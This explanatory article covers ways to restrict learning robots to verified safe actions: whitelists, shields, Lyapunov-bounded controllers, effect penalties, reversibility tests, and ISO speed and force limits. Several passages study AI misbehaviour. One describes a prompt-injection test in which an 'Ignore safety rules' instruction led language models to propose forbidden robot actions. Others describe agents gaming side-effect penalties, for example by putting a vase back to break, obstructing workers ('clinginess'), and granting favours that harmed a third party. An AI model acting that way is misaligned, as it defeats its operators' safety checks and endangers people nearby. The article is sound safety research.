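# Restricting robots to verified safe actions: whitelists, competence certification and bounded action spaces

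## What it means to permit only approved actions

A robot restricted to approved actions can carry out only movements or tasks that have passed some check. An engineer may have put them on a list, a calculation may have proved them safe in the robot's current situation, or tests may have shown that the robot performs them reliably. The approach matters most for robots that learn their behaviour. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) point out that standard training methods optimise how well a robot does its task without guaranteeing that it respects safety limits. The robot's surroundings can make safety harder still to ensure, and *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) describes robots that work close to people, rely on noisy sensors and carry loads whose weight distribution nobody has measured.

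One example is a warehouse robot made up of an arm on a mobile base. It fetches boxes of up to 15 kg from shelves and carries them to a packing table. Its base can drive at up to 2 metres per second (m/s), and it shares the aisles with pallets, forklifts and occasionally people.

### Refusing by default

The people responsible for a robot can block the actions they know are dangerous and allow everything else, or they can allow only the actions they have approved. People who secure computers have long faced the same choice. *Guide to Application Whitelisting* (Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2015), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, contrasts antivirus software, which blocks known bad programs and permits all others, with whitelisting, which permits only known good programs. It also defines a graylist for items that nobody has yet judged good or bad, which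 an administrator might review before use.

Any list of actions will have gaps, but a gap in a list of forbidden actions is more dangerous than a gap in a list of approved ones. Suppose nobody at the warehouse thought about stacking boxes on a wet pallet. If the robot may do whatever is not forbidden, people may discover the omission through an accident, whereas if it may do only what is approved, they will discover it when the robot leaves a box on the floor. In *Worrying about the Vase*, TurnTrout makes this argument for AI agents in general, writing that an incomplete whitelist "means missed opportunities, but not unsafe behavior".

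The whitelist in that essay lists the permitted effects on objects, and the agent loses reward for causing any other change. In 100 randomly generated grid worlds, at reasonable levels of simulated sensor noise, the whitelist agent completed every level without a side effect, while an ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases. These are toy worlds, and the essay acknowledges that the method would miss some harms. For example, passing a strong magnet over a hard drive destroys the data, but the object is still a hard drive, so the agent would lose no reward. The claim about missed opportunities therefore holds only for harms that the list's categories can describe.

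Permitting only approved actions also requires that doing nothing be safe. Refusing by default was developed for access to information, where a user whose request fails keeps the access they already had. In *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security*, Massacci argues that this reasoning fails when software controls physical things, and describes two cases in which a refusal led to a dangerous state. In the Finnish city of Lappeenranta, a network attack cut heating controllers off from their server, and they kept rebooting to restore the connection until the heating shut down. On the Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 Max that crashed in March 2019, the pilots tried to take back control from the anti-stall software, but the software, acting on faulty sensor data, pushed the aircraft into a dive.

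Stopping is usually harmless for the warehouse robot, but much less so when the arm is holding a 15 kg box above someone's head or the base is blocking a fire exit. Whoever approves the robot therefore can't rely on a plain stop in every situation and has to choose a *fallback action*, a known safe action that runs when the robot's proposed action fails the check.

### The actions a robot can take and the ones that are safe

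Four terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The *state* is everything relevant about the robot and its surroundings at one moment, including the base's position and speed, what the gripper holds, and where people are standing. An *action* is what the controller selects at one step. Depending on the level of control, it may be a motor command, a motion, a skill such as "pick up a box", or a call to a software tool. A *policy* is the rule, often a trained neural network, that selects an action from what the robot observes. The *reward* is a number that scores each step during training, such as one point per delivered box, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the total. If the reward counts only boxes, training does not favor policies that slow down for people.

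The set of all actions that the controller can select is the *action space*. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count "taking no action" as a member of it, usually as a command of all zeros. Inside the action space A lies the *safe action set* S(s), the actions that are in fact safe in state s. Inside that lies the *verified safe action set* V(s), the actions that some checking method can prove safe:

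V(s) ⊆ S(s) ⊆ A

An action belongs to S(s) only if every state it might lead to is safe and still offers a safe next action. The check must therefore consider later steps as well as the next one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which must slow down long before it reaches the edge. Designers can also specify the safe action set directly. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Walter, Markgraf and colleagues, 2025) explains that when designers derive the set from a set of safe states, the calculation often encloses all possible next states in a slightly larger set, and so misses some safe actions.

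The set of actions that software can verify as safe can be smaller than the set that is actually safe. A base that moves at speed v and brakes at rate b needs v²/2b metres to stop. Suppose a pallet stands 0.5 m ahead and the robot, with its present load, brakes at 2.25 m/s². Ignoring the distance it covers before the brakes engage, any speed up to 1.5 m/s is safe. The checking software has no measurement of the load, so it assumes the weakest braking that the engineers consider possible, 1 m/s², and can prove safety only up to 1 m/s. In this state the action space runs from 0 to 2 m/s, the safe action set from 0 to 1.5, and the verified safe action set from 0 to 1. The software will reject 1.2 m/s although it is safe, but it will never approve an unsafe speed such as 1.7 m/s as long as its assumption about the brakes is true.

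That condition applies to every proof of this kind. Krasowski and colleagues require a model that covers all the safety-relevant behaviour of the real robot and its surroundings, and say that provably safe methods do not apply without one. They also note that engineers often weaken the definition of "safe" so that an unavoidable collision caused by someone else does not count against the robot. A forklift driving into the stationary warehouse robot would be an example.

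### Four ways of restricting a robot

A *whitelist* is a list of permitted actions or effects, with everything else refused or penalised by default. The warehouse robot's list might hold four skills: drive to a marked station, pick up a box, place a box on the packing table, and stop. A supervisor can read the whole list in a minute, which is much of its appeal. But listing a skill permits it in every state unless someone attaches conditions, and an entry can become outdated. Sedgewick and colleagues advise against whitelisting programs by file name alone, because an attacker can replace a file without changing its name. A robot whitelist that identifies skills only by name would likewise still permit a picking routine after engineers had retrained it.

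A *bounded action space* is an action space restricted by fixed limits that hold in every state. If the engineers cap the base's speed at 1 m/s, the cap applies both beside a pallet and in an empty aisle. Because the cap does not depend on the surroundings, a dirty camera cannot weaken it, but the cap also cannot ensure that the remaining actions are safe. At 1 m/s the robot needs about 0.22 m to stop even with good brakes, so it will hit a pallet 0.1 m ahead.

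A *shield* is a component that checks each proposed action at run time and blocks or changes unsafe ones. Alshiekh and colleagues compute their shield in advance from a formal safety specification and a coarse model of the environment. It can give the learning program a list of safe actions before each choice, or correct the choice afterwards. *Follow the STARs* (2025) describes shields as treating the policy as a black box and intervening only if the system would otherwise violate its specification. A shield on the warehouse robot would allow 2 m/s in a clear aisle and limit it to 1 m/s near the pallet, but it could apply the lower limit only if the sensors detected the pallet.

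A *learned constraint* is a safety limit acquired from data or through training penalties, without a proof that it holds. The data may be recordings of skilled people at work. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) presents a method for inferring the limits that experts were observing. Training can also push the policy away from violations. Mestres and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their training method keeps the violation within a bound that shrinks as the estimates improve and the number of trial runs grows. They also trained policies in simulation, then ran them on a humanoid robot and a small drone without further training. They acknowledge that the practical version did not meet some of the proof's assumptions, so the robots' success is experimental evidence and is not guaranteed by the theorem.

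### Soft, probabilistic and hard assurance

Any of these restrictions can come with stronger or weaker assurance. Brunke and colleagues distinguish three levels of assurance using a constraint function c, which is zero or negative when the robot respects a limit. If the robot must stay at least half a metre from people, c could be 0.5 minus the distance in metres to the nearest person.

With *soft* assurance, the designers only encourage the robot to respect the limit. They may allow c to rise above zero but add a penalty to the training objective when it does. Or they may cap the expected total of some cost over a whole run, E[Σ c] ≤ d. Two robots can have the same expected total but different chances of incurring any cost on a given run. Suppose the cost is the number of times the robot bumps a shelf, and the cap is 0.1 bumps per trip. A robot that bumps one shelf on every tenth trip meets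 the cap, and so does a robot that makes 99 clean trips and then bumps ten shelves on the hundredth. The chance of a trip with any bump is 10% for the first robot and 1% for the second, which is why Mestres and colleagues treat limits on expected cost and limits on probability as different requirements.

*Probabilistic* assurance sets a minimum probability p that the robot respects the limit: Pr(c ≤ 0) ≥ p. The strength of this assurance depends on the period it covers. Brunke and colleagues state the condition for each time step, and Mestres and colleagues state it for an entire run. A robot that makes ten decisions a second and respects its limit with probability 0.999 at each one has about a 37% chance (0.999 to the power 1,000) of getting through 100 seconds without a violation, if violations at different steps are independent.

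*Hard* assurance requires c ≤ 0 to hold at every step, for every disturbance that the model allows. Brunke and colleagues observe that limits on what motors may do are typically hard, even where limits on the robot's state are soft.

Researchers disagree to some extent about how strictly to require hard safety guarantees. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* calls hard constraints inadequate where chance plays a part, since the probability of a violation can rarely be reduced to zero. Krasowski and colleagues consider them necessary wherever a failure would be disastrous, and favour probabilistic methods where errors and disturbances cannot be firmly bounded. The choice then depends largely on whether such bounds exist. They plausibly do for brakes, but are harder to find for a person who may step out from behind a shelf. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning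 Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends soft penalties during training and a hard filter when the robot runs, and accepts that the filter needs an accurate model and will be overcautious.

Within one robot, enforcement can also be stronger than the evidence that the approved skills are safe. The software may block every skill that is not on the whitelist, while the evidence for the listed skills comes from a few hundred trials.

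### Coverage, hazard coverage and robustness

Three measures help in judging a restriction. The first, *coverage*, is the share of safe and useful behaviour that it still permits. Half a metre from the pallet, where speeds up to 1.5 m/s are safe, the verified safe action set permits speeds up to 1 m/s, or two thirds of the safe range. A fixed cap of 0.5 m/s would permit one third there, and only a quarter in an open aisle where the full 2 m/s is safe. Speed is a crude measure of coverage, so a warehouse manager would do better to count the deliveries that the robot can still complete.

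*Hazard coverage* is the share of the ways a robot could do harm that a restriction addresses. A restriction can block every action it forbids and still have low hazard coverage. *ROSClaw* (Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) placed a checking layer between language models and real robots. The layer accepted commands only through approved interfaces and, on a small wheeled robot, limited forward speed to 1 m/s. Under adversarial instructions such as "Ignore safety rules", the four models proposed a forbidden action in 9% to 43% of trials, and the layer blocked all of them. But it left collision avoidance and workspace limits to other layers, apart from an optional guard against driving forward into obstacles. Without that guard, the checking layer would not have blocked a command that drove the robot into somebody's legs at 0.9 m/s.

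*Robustness* is how well the protection holds when the model, sensors, surroundings or instructions differ from what was assumed. Suppose a spill on the warehouse floor cuts the robot's braking to 0.8 m/s², below the checker's worst-case value of 1 m/s². The robot now needs 0.625 m to stop from 1 m/s, the speed that was proved safe, so it hits the pallet. If the engineers assumed 0.5 m/s² instead, the protection would hold despite the spill, but the checker would pass only speeds up to about 0.7 m/s, and coverage in good conditions would fall from 67% to 47%.

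### What the approver has to decide

Someone has to settle these trade-offs before the warehouse robot starts work. The decisions come in a rough order because each one limits the options for the next, but a late result can reopen an early question. For instance, if tests show that the gripper drops soft bags, the approver may exclude bags from the conditions of use.

1. Under which *operating conditions* is the approval valid (which aisles, objects, people, loads and lighting), and what counts as harm there?
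2. Should the list contain motor commands, controllers, whole skills or effects?
3. Which limits on speed, force and reach should hold everywhere?
4. Which of the remaining actions are safe only in some states, and what model of the robot and the people around it supports that judgement?
5. What tests or proofs must a learned skill pass before it counts as within the robot's *competence*, meaning that it fails no more often than a stated rate under the stated conditions?
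6. Which component enforces all this while the robot runs, whoever or whatever gives the instructions, and what is the fallback action?
7. Who may add an action later, and on what evidence?
8. Which standards and laws must the finished robot satisfy?

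## Choosing what to list: commands, controllers, skills or effects

The warehouse engineers can whitelist the same delivery in several ways. They could list the motor commands that make up the trip, the controllers that generate those commands, or the skill "place a box on the packing table". They could also list only the intended effect, that a box moves from a shelf to the table. They can usually prove more about a motor command than about a skill, but those proofs are less relevant to the harm they want to prevent.

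### Motor commands

An entry at the lowest level might be "turn both wheels forward at one revolution per second for the next tenth of a second". If the wheels are 20 cm across, the base will move about 6 cm, even if a badly trained policy selects the command. But the entry contains no information about the robot's surroundings, so it allows the command in front of somebody's feet as well as in an empty aisle.

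Lists of motor commands also become very long. An arm with six joints and ten permitted torques per joint has a million possible combinations. Perkins and Barto (2002), in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, met this problem with a simulated arm of only three joints. Learning programs that chose among fixed torques could hardly ever bring the arm to its target, and a sufficient set of torques would have been "unmanageably large". Engineers therefore tend to set numerical limits on speed, force and reach instead of listing motor commands.

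### Controllers

A controller is a rule that repeatedly reads the robot's state and calculates motor commands to achieve a specific goal. "Fold the arm into the carrying position" could be one entry on the warehouse robot's list. A learning program can then choose a controller every second instead of choosing torques. For some sets of controllers, engineers can prove where the robot will end up no matter which ones the program chooses.

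The proof by Perkins and Barto uses a *Lyapunov function*, which assigns a number L(s) to each state s. This number is positive everywhere outside a target set of states T and falls as the system moves towards T. Energy is often used as the Lyapunov function. For example, a rolling ball loses energy to friction until it stops. For the warehouse arm, T could contain the states in which the arm is folded and almost still, and L could combine the joints' distances from their folded positions with their speeds.

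The engineers must find a fixed amount Δ > 0 such that, for every state s outside T, every controller on the list and every state s′ that might follow,

s′ ∈ T or L(s) − L(s′) ≥ Δ.

The robot then reaches T within L(s)/Δ steps, rounded up. After that many decreases of at least Δ, L would be zero or less, which is impossible outside T. If L starts at 12 and every controller lowers it by at least 0.5 per second, the arm is folded within 24 seconds. Until then L never rises above 12, which limits how far the arm can stray. Because the condition covers every controller on the list, the guarantee holds however the learning program chooses among them.

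Random disturbances can make it impossible to guarantee that L falls at every step. For this case, Perkins and Barto prove a weaker result, that the robot eventually reaches T with probability 1 if L has an upper limit outside T and each step has at least some fixed positive probability of lowering L by Δ or reaching T. Engineers can no longer guarantee a maximum time to reach T, although the probability of a long delay shrinks exponentially with its length.

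They tried the method on a simulated pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it directly. The program had to swing the pendulum back and forth until it had enough energy to reach the top, and L was the energy still missing. In the first experiment, both permitted controllers always added energy. In the second, the program could also apply a constant torque in either direction, which sometimes removed energy. Each experiment had 25 runs of 20,000 learning trials, with a test after each trial.

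The restricted program brought the pendulum to the top in every trial, and its longest test took 35.2 seconds. With the constant torques added, 4% of the first ten tests in each run reached the limit of 900 steps, even though the two reliable controllers were still on the list. The guarantee therefore depends on excluding unreliable controllers as well as including reliable ones.

The restriction made the program somewhat slower. Over the last 1,000 tests, the restricted program averaged 21.0 seconds, compared with 19.8 with the constant torques and 18.7 for the least restricted program in the study. Turning the pendulum around sharply at the end of each swing is faster, but the restriction ruled this out because it briefly removes energy.

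The guarantee also covers only what L measures. If L depends only on joint positions and speeds, the arm can approach its folded position as proved and still hit a worker's shoulder on the way. Engineers also need to find a suitable L. Perkins and Barto aim their method at tasks such as reaching a region, staying in it or following a path, and accept that finding L may be hard even for these. For a task such as sorting mixed parcels, it is difficult to think of a quantity that would fall steadily as the robot works.

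### Skills

A supervisor can understand an entry such as "pick up a box from a shelf", and developers use lists of such skills to tell language models what they may ask a robot to do. But it is much harder to prove anything about a skill. A learned picking skill involves hundreds of small decisions about where to grip and how hard to pull, and the evidence for its reliability is usually a failure rate measured in tests.

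The name of a skill leaves out most of what matters for safety. A robot can succeed at picking up the right box even if it knocks the neighbouring box onto the floor. A more useful entry would state when the skill may start (base stationary, box under 15 kg, nobody within a metre), how it must end (box held, arm folded) and what it must leave undisturbed. Engineers can often prove that the software will not start the skill unless the sensors report those starting conditions, but they still have to test what happens after it starts.

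### Effects on the world

A list of effects leaves the robot free to choose its movements but restricts what they may change. In the whitelisting scheme that TurnTrout proposed in 2018, the agent keeps a set of probabilities for the identity of each object it recognises. Suppose the warehouse robot assigns an object a 90% probability of being an intact box and a 10% probability of being a crushed one. It drives forward and looks again, and the probabilities are now 20% and 80%, so 0.7 has moved from "intact" to "crushed". Unless the list permits that change, the robot loses reward in proportion to the 0.7.

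The agent learns the list from examples, such as videos of acceptable changes. Each change has a direction, so permission to fold flat cardboard into a box does not include permission to flatten a box. In the grid-world tests, heavier sensor noise mostly made the whitelist agent less useful. It failed up to ten of the 100 levels, while the ordinary learner failed none.

This scheme penalises actions but does not block them. Suppose a delivery earns one point and the penalty is one point per unit of probability moved. Driving over the box incurs a penalty of 0.7 points, so a policy that maximises reward will do it if the shortcut leaves time for one more delivery. Doubling the penalty rate raises this to 1.4 points, which prevents that shortcut but not one that leaves time for two more deliveries.

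Experiments with software agents show that much harm can remain despite a penalty. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents did favours for one another, some of which harmed an absent team. A penalty cut the rate of harm among favours designed as traps from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also reduced the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. Telling the agents what their earlier actions had broken worked better. With the more effective version of this feedback, the rate of harm fell to 20.7% and the favour rate rose to 87%.

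TurnTrout sees an advantage in a penalty, because the agent can still act when every option has some unlisted effect. The agent in Zhang and colleagues (2018) instead strictly obeys a list of features it may change, and can ask a person about a few others. This requires someone to describe the surroundings as a complete set of features, which TurnTrout doubts is practical outside toy problems. For example, it may be unclear whether a door slightly ajar counts as open.

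Both versions depend on how people divide the world into things that can change. Moving a box from shelf 14 to shelf 41 changes no object's category, so the whitelist agent receives no penalty, although the stock record is now wrong. The wiped hard drive goes unpenalised for the same reason. Categories can also shift as the agent learns. In one of TurnTrout's examples, an agent penalised for breaking up a tiled floor learns to represent the floor as separate tiles, so removing them no longer counts as a change.

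Generalising from examples causes further problems. A reader pointed out that permission to repaint any tile in any colour would need an entry for each change from one colour to another, or 90 entries for ten colours. But an agent that filled in the missing entries by analogy might see examples of a traffic light turning from red to green and conclude that it may turn a light from green to red. TurnTrout agreed and suggested accepting the restriction on tiles.

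Slow damage can also escape most of the penalty, because the scheme reduces the penalty when a change in belief might be sensor noise. If a carton sags a little every minute under the robot's arm, the robot might never be penalized much.

TurnTrout calls the deepest problem *clinginess*, meaning that the agent not only avoids making changes but also tries to stop other people from making them. If a worker opens a carton and "closed box to open box" is not on the list, the robot loses reward, so training can favour policies that keep cartons away from workers. One reader considered this the most damning failure, because a safeguard should at least not spoil a system that already behaves well. That reader thought the method might be useful for housecleaning robots but not for far more capable systems.

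An obvious fix is to penalize the robot only for changes that would not have happened without it. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) tested this idea in small grid worlds by comparing the actual state with three *baselines*.

- **The starting state.** An agent had to cross a restaurant where a conveyor belt was carrying sushi to a hungry customer. Under two of the three measures of difference, it took the dish off the belt so that nobody could eat it.
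- **The state if the agent had never acted.** This removed the reason to interfere with the sushi. But an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt could collect the reward and then put the vase back to break, because the vase would have broken without it. Several versions of the penalty produced this behaviour.
- **The state if the agent had skipped only its latest action.** This removed the reason to put the vase back. On its own it misses delayed harm, since a vase that the agent has just placed on a belt is still whole. The researchers therefore simulated both states forward and compared their futures.

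With the third baseline, two of the three measures avoided the bad behaviour in all three main test worlds. The method still assumes that skipping an action is harmless. For a car on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so the agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. A warehouse robot moving at 2 m/s has a similar problem.

People's reactions are harder to handle. Suppose a worker opens a carton because the robot delivered it. The worker would not have opened it if the robot had stayed still, so the comparison still penalizes the robot. If the designers exempt everything people do, the robot can avoid the penalty by getting a person to do the damage.

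Researchers still use the one-action comparison, as in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025). But Krakovna's group gave their agents a perfect simulator, and *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) describes penalties of this kind as limited to fairly simple settings such as grid worlds, because they need states the agent can observe. For a real warehouse, an effects list is more plausible as an extra training signal than as the main protection.

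### Actions the robot can undo

Another way to avoid listing every harm is to approve any action the robot can reverse. *Don't Do Things You Can't Undo* (Kruusmaa, Gavšin and Eppendahl, 2007) argues that the worst actions, such as falling down stairs, tend to be irreversible. It treats an action as reversible if a second action returns the robot to within a small distance of its starting state.

The test robot was a Khepera, a two-wheeled cylinder about 7 cm across with eight proximity sensors. It had pairs of opposite movements, such as a short step forward and a short step back. It made a movement, tried to reverse it, compared its sensor readings from before and after, and then made a random movement. Suppose the front sensor reads 8 units before the robot pushes an object 2 units forward and backs up. The wheel counters return to their old values, but the sensor now reads 10. From this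 difference, the robot can learn that it failed to undo the push, even without a definition of a collision.

The researchers then tested how well they could predict collisions from past failures to reverse. For comparison, they trained a standard learning program with a signal that reported collisions directly. When the robot moved only back and forth, both methods made about 80% correct predictions within 200 to 300 steps. When it could also turn, both needed around 2,000 steps. This is good evidence that a general rule can produce obstacle avoidance in a simple setting, but weaker evidence for safety, because the robot had to bump into things to learn and the researchers scored its predictions without making it refuse any action.

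In the same trial, the test gave misleading results when the wheels caught on an uneven patch of floor. Every action appeared perfectly reversible because the robot always ended where it had begun. The sensors used to check the reversal can also miss harm. If the warehouse arm squeezes a worker's hand against a shelf and then withdraws, the distances all return to their earlier values.

Allowing only reversible actions also forbids too much. In *Intrinsic Robot Safety through Reversibility of Actions*, Gavšin (2011) notes that many useful actions, such as cleaning a floor, are irreversible, and that a robot guided by reversibility alone would mostly do nothing. He therefore applies the designers' rules first and tests reversibility only where no rule fits. If a cleaning robot wants to push a chair and has no rule about chairs, the software estimates the effort of going around the chair and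 pushing it back, and blocks the push if that effort exceeds a threshold.

A plain yes-or-no test also ignores the size of the damage. Once the robot has broken one vase it can't return to the starting state, so breaking a hundred more makes no difference to the result. Krakovna and colleagues instead average the loss of access over all states:

d = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0).

The sum runs over every state x in S, the set of all states. R(s, x) measures how easily the agent can get from its current state s to x, and b is the baseline state. If R is 1 for reachable and 0 for unreachable, an action that cuts off 10 of 1,000 states scores 0.01, and one that cuts off 500 scores 0.5. In a grid world where the agent had to move a box, it pushed the box somewhere recoverable under this measure and into a corner under the plain test. The exact calculation compares every pair of states,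 which is impractical beyond grid worlds.

### Safe entries in an unsafe order

At any of these levels, two entries can each be safe under the conditions they were approved for but dangerous when one follows the other. Suppose the warehouse robot has passed tests for lifting a box at arm's length while stationary, and for driving and braking with a box held close, but has never been tested driving with its arm extended.

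Suppose the robot weighs 60 kg, with its centre of mass 0.3 m behind the front wheels and 0.3 m above the floor. It holds a 15 kg box 0.6 m in front of those wheels, at a height of 1.6 m. While it stands still, its own weight resists tipping with a moment of about 176 newton-metres and the box pulls it forward with about 88, which leaves a margin of 88. Braking at 2.25 m/s² adds a forward moment of about 95, which exceeds that margin, so the robot starts to tip over. If it holds the same box 0.5 m above the floor and 0.3 m behind the front wheels, the same braking adds a forward moment of only 57 while about 220 newton-metres resist it, so the robot stays upright.

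The first action ends in a state that the second action's approval did not cover. Adding "arm folded" to the starting conditions for driving fixes this pair, but 20 skills make 400 ordered pairs, and some hazards build up over more than two actions. For example, a robot that needs 0.8 m to get out of an aisle 2.4 m wide could set down three boxes side by side, each 0.6 m wide. Two boxes leave a gap of 1.2 m, but the third reduces it to 0.6 m, which is too narrow for the robot to leave.

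A Lyapunov function shared by all the controllers can prevent some of these failures. Perkins and Barto gave a learning program five controllers for their simulated arm, three that moved it to the target and two that folded it into other positions. They scored each test with a penalty that combined distance from the target with motor effort. A program that could switch freely among the controllers had a lower average penalty than one whose controllers all had to lower the same Lyapunov function (284 against 320), but its worst single test scored 244,510, against 2,412 for the restricted program. The comparison somewhat favors the restricted program, since the two folding controllers never reach the target on their own.

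Where no shared function exists, the check has to look ahead from the robot's current state. For example, whether a third box in the aisle is safe depends on where the first two are, and a fixed list of skills does not record their positions.

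## Setting fixed limits on speed, force and reach

A fixed limit works without a record of where the last two boxes went, and it also covers skills that developers add later. Manufacturers bound the action spaces of industrial robots by limiting how far each joint may turn, which region the arm may enter, how fast it may move and how hard it may push. The main rules are in the international standard ISO 10218. Its first part is for robot manufacturers and its second is for *integrators*, the firms that install robots in workplaces.

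### Separating the limits from the task software

A limit written into the same program as the policy can fail whenever that program fails. Engineers therefore use a separate safety controller, usually with two channels that check each other. The controller compares the measured joint positions and speeds with the limits, and stops the motors if the arm exceeds a limit. The policy can request a speed of 2 m/s, but it cannot change the limits.

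*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218. The safety functions in the 2025 edition include software limits on the workspace, speed monitoring, and limits on stopping time and distance. The edition also calls for ways to verify the settings of these functions, such as checksums, so that a changed speed cap is noticed.

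Another standard, ISO 13849-1, grades safety functions from performance level a to performance level e. The grade depends on the average probability per hour of a dangerous failure, one that stops the function from doing its job. For level d, this probability is at least one in ten million but below one in a million. Hartmann's group reports that ISO 10218-1:2025 requires level d for most robots. It accepts level b, which allows a probability of up to one in 100,000, for robots whose moving parts weigh no more than 10 kg and which can't exceed 50 newtons (N) of force or a speed of 0.25 m/s.

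If the warehouse robot works 4,000 hours a year and its speed limiter only just meets level d, the limiter would fail dangerously about once in 250 years. A fleet of 100 such robots would have one such failure about every two and a half years. A failure could hurt somebody only if the robot also tried to exceed the limit before anyone noticed the fault. The grade covers only the limiter's reliability, so a level d limiter set to 2 m/s would still allow the arm to hit somebody at 1.9 m/s.

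### Keeping a protective distance

Engineers have two main ways of choosing limits for a robot that works near people. The first, *speed and separation monitoring*, requires the robot to stop before a person can reach it. NIST, the US standards institute, helped draft the detailed rules for this method in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification published in 2016. The specification gives the minimum distance as a sum:

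S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h is the distance the person covers while the robot reacts and stops.
- S_r is the distance the robot covers before it starts to brake.
- S_s is the robot's braking distance.
- C is how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it.
- Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

If nobody measures the person's speed, the calculation uses 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk. Suppose the warehouse arm moves towards a worker at 0.5 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes steadily to a stop in 0.3 seconds. The worker covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m in those 0.4 seconds. The arm covers 0.05 m before braking and 0.075 m while braking. Adding 0.2 m for the last three terms together gives a minimum distance of about 0.97 m.

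At 1.0 m/s, the same brakes need 0.6 seconds to stop the arm. The worker covers 1.12 m, and the arm covers 0.1 m before braking and 0.3 m while braking, so the minimum distance rises to about 1.72 m. Most of the increase comes from the worker's extra walking time, so the result depends heavily on the assumed walking speed. If the worker runs at 3 m/s, even the slower arm needs about 1.53 m, and a system set to 0.97 m will react too late.

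It is easy to get the inputs wrong, even in published calculations. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) quotes the specification, which defines the distance as measured from any hazardous moving part of the robot. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) calculates a minimum of about 0.8 m for an arm moving at 0.5 m/s, but measures it from the robot's base. If the arm is reaching 0.5 m towards the person, its tip is only about 0.3 m away when the system orders a stop.

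The braking distance needs similar care. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives an example of an arm with a top speed of 5 m/s that stops in 0.1 seconds and 0.05 m. The resulting minimum separation is 0.236 m, before the allowances for reaching and for error in the person's position. But steady braking from 5 m/s in 0.1 seconds takes 0.25 m, which would raise the minimum to about 0.44 m. An arm that brakes steadily to a stop within 0.05 m in that time can't have been moving faster than 1 m/s.

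Installers often turn the distances into zones. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes a green zone where the robot runs at full speed, a yellow zone where it slows down and a red zone where it stops. The warehouse arm could run at 1.0 m/s while everyone is more than 1.72 m away, slow to 0.5 m/s when someone comes closer, and stop at 0.97 m. A system that tracks people continuously could instead recalculate the permitted speed as they move, making the limit depend on the state.

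These figures assume that the warehouse robot's base is parked. If the base is driving towards the worker, its speed adds to the arm's. ISO 10218-2:2025 excludes robots mounted on mobile platforms, so the engineers can use its method but can't rely on it to cover the whole machine.

### Limiting the force of contact

The second method, *power and force limiting*, lets the robot touch people but limits the force and pressure. ISO/TS 15066 sets separate limits for different parts of the body. In *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) trace these limits largely to a study at the University of Mainz. Researchers there pressed a measuring device against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded when the pressure began to hurt. They tested only slow, sustained contact. For contact shorter than half a second, the specification generally allows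 at least twice the force, because tissue tolerates brief loads better.

The force limit for the hand is 140 N in slow contact (slightly less than the weight of a 15 kg box) and 280 N in brief contact. For the back, the limits are 210 N and 420 N.

A robot can't directly control the force of a collision that has not happened yet, so engineers convert the force limit into a speed limit. The specification's model treats the robot and the body part as two masses, m_R and m_H, with a spring of stiffness k between them to represent the flesh. The spring is most compressed when both masses are moving at the same speed. If the robot arrived at speed v, the masses have by then lost kinetic energy of ½v² × m_R m_H/(m_R + m_H), and the spring has stored it as F²/2k, where F is the force on the body. Setting F to its limit gives the highest permitted speed:

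v_max = (F_max/√k) × √(1/m_R + 1/m_H)

For a body part trapped against something solid, m_H is in effect infinite and the last term disappears.

The specification estimates m_R as half the mass of the robot's moving parts plus the load. Suppose the moving parts of the warehouse arm weigh 20 kg, so that m_R is 10 kg with an empty gripper and 25 kg with a 15 kg box. The specification gives the hand a mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 N per millimetre, and the back 40 kg and 35 N per millimetre. With the limits for brief contact, the permitted speeds are:

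| Contact | Empty gripper | Holding a 15 kg box |
|---|---|---|
| Hand, free to move away | 1.36 m/s | 1.34 m/s |
| Hand, trapped against a shelf | 0.32 m/s | 0.20 m/s |
| Back, free to move away | 0.79 m/s | 0.57 m/s |

A free hand is so light that the arm knocks it aside and the load makes almost no difference, but a trapped hand has to absorb all the energy. A speed cap that holds in every state must suit the worst case, which here limits it to 0.20 m/s. Zanella's group recommends the stricter limits for slow contact wherever the robot could trap somebody, which would halve the cap to 0.10 m/s.

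### Disputes over the contact limits

Converting force to speed has proved unreliable, partly because the specification is ambiguous. It defines brief contact both by how long it lasts and by whether the person can move away. If an arm hits a trapped hand and immediately pulls back, the contact meets the first test but not the second. In *ISO/TS 15066*, Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) found that the permitted speed for one commercial arm was 1.25 m/s under one reading and 0.28 m/s under another.

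They then drove four commercial arms into a device that measures contact force. They did not test the faster reading for the hand, because they expected forces above the device's 500 N maximum. At the slower speeds, which should have produced 280 N, one arm struck with 427 N. For the back, the model usually overestimated the force. One arm produced 191 N or less at a speed that should have produced 420 N. The model can therefore allow dangerous speeds near a person's hands and require unnecessarily slow ones near the back.

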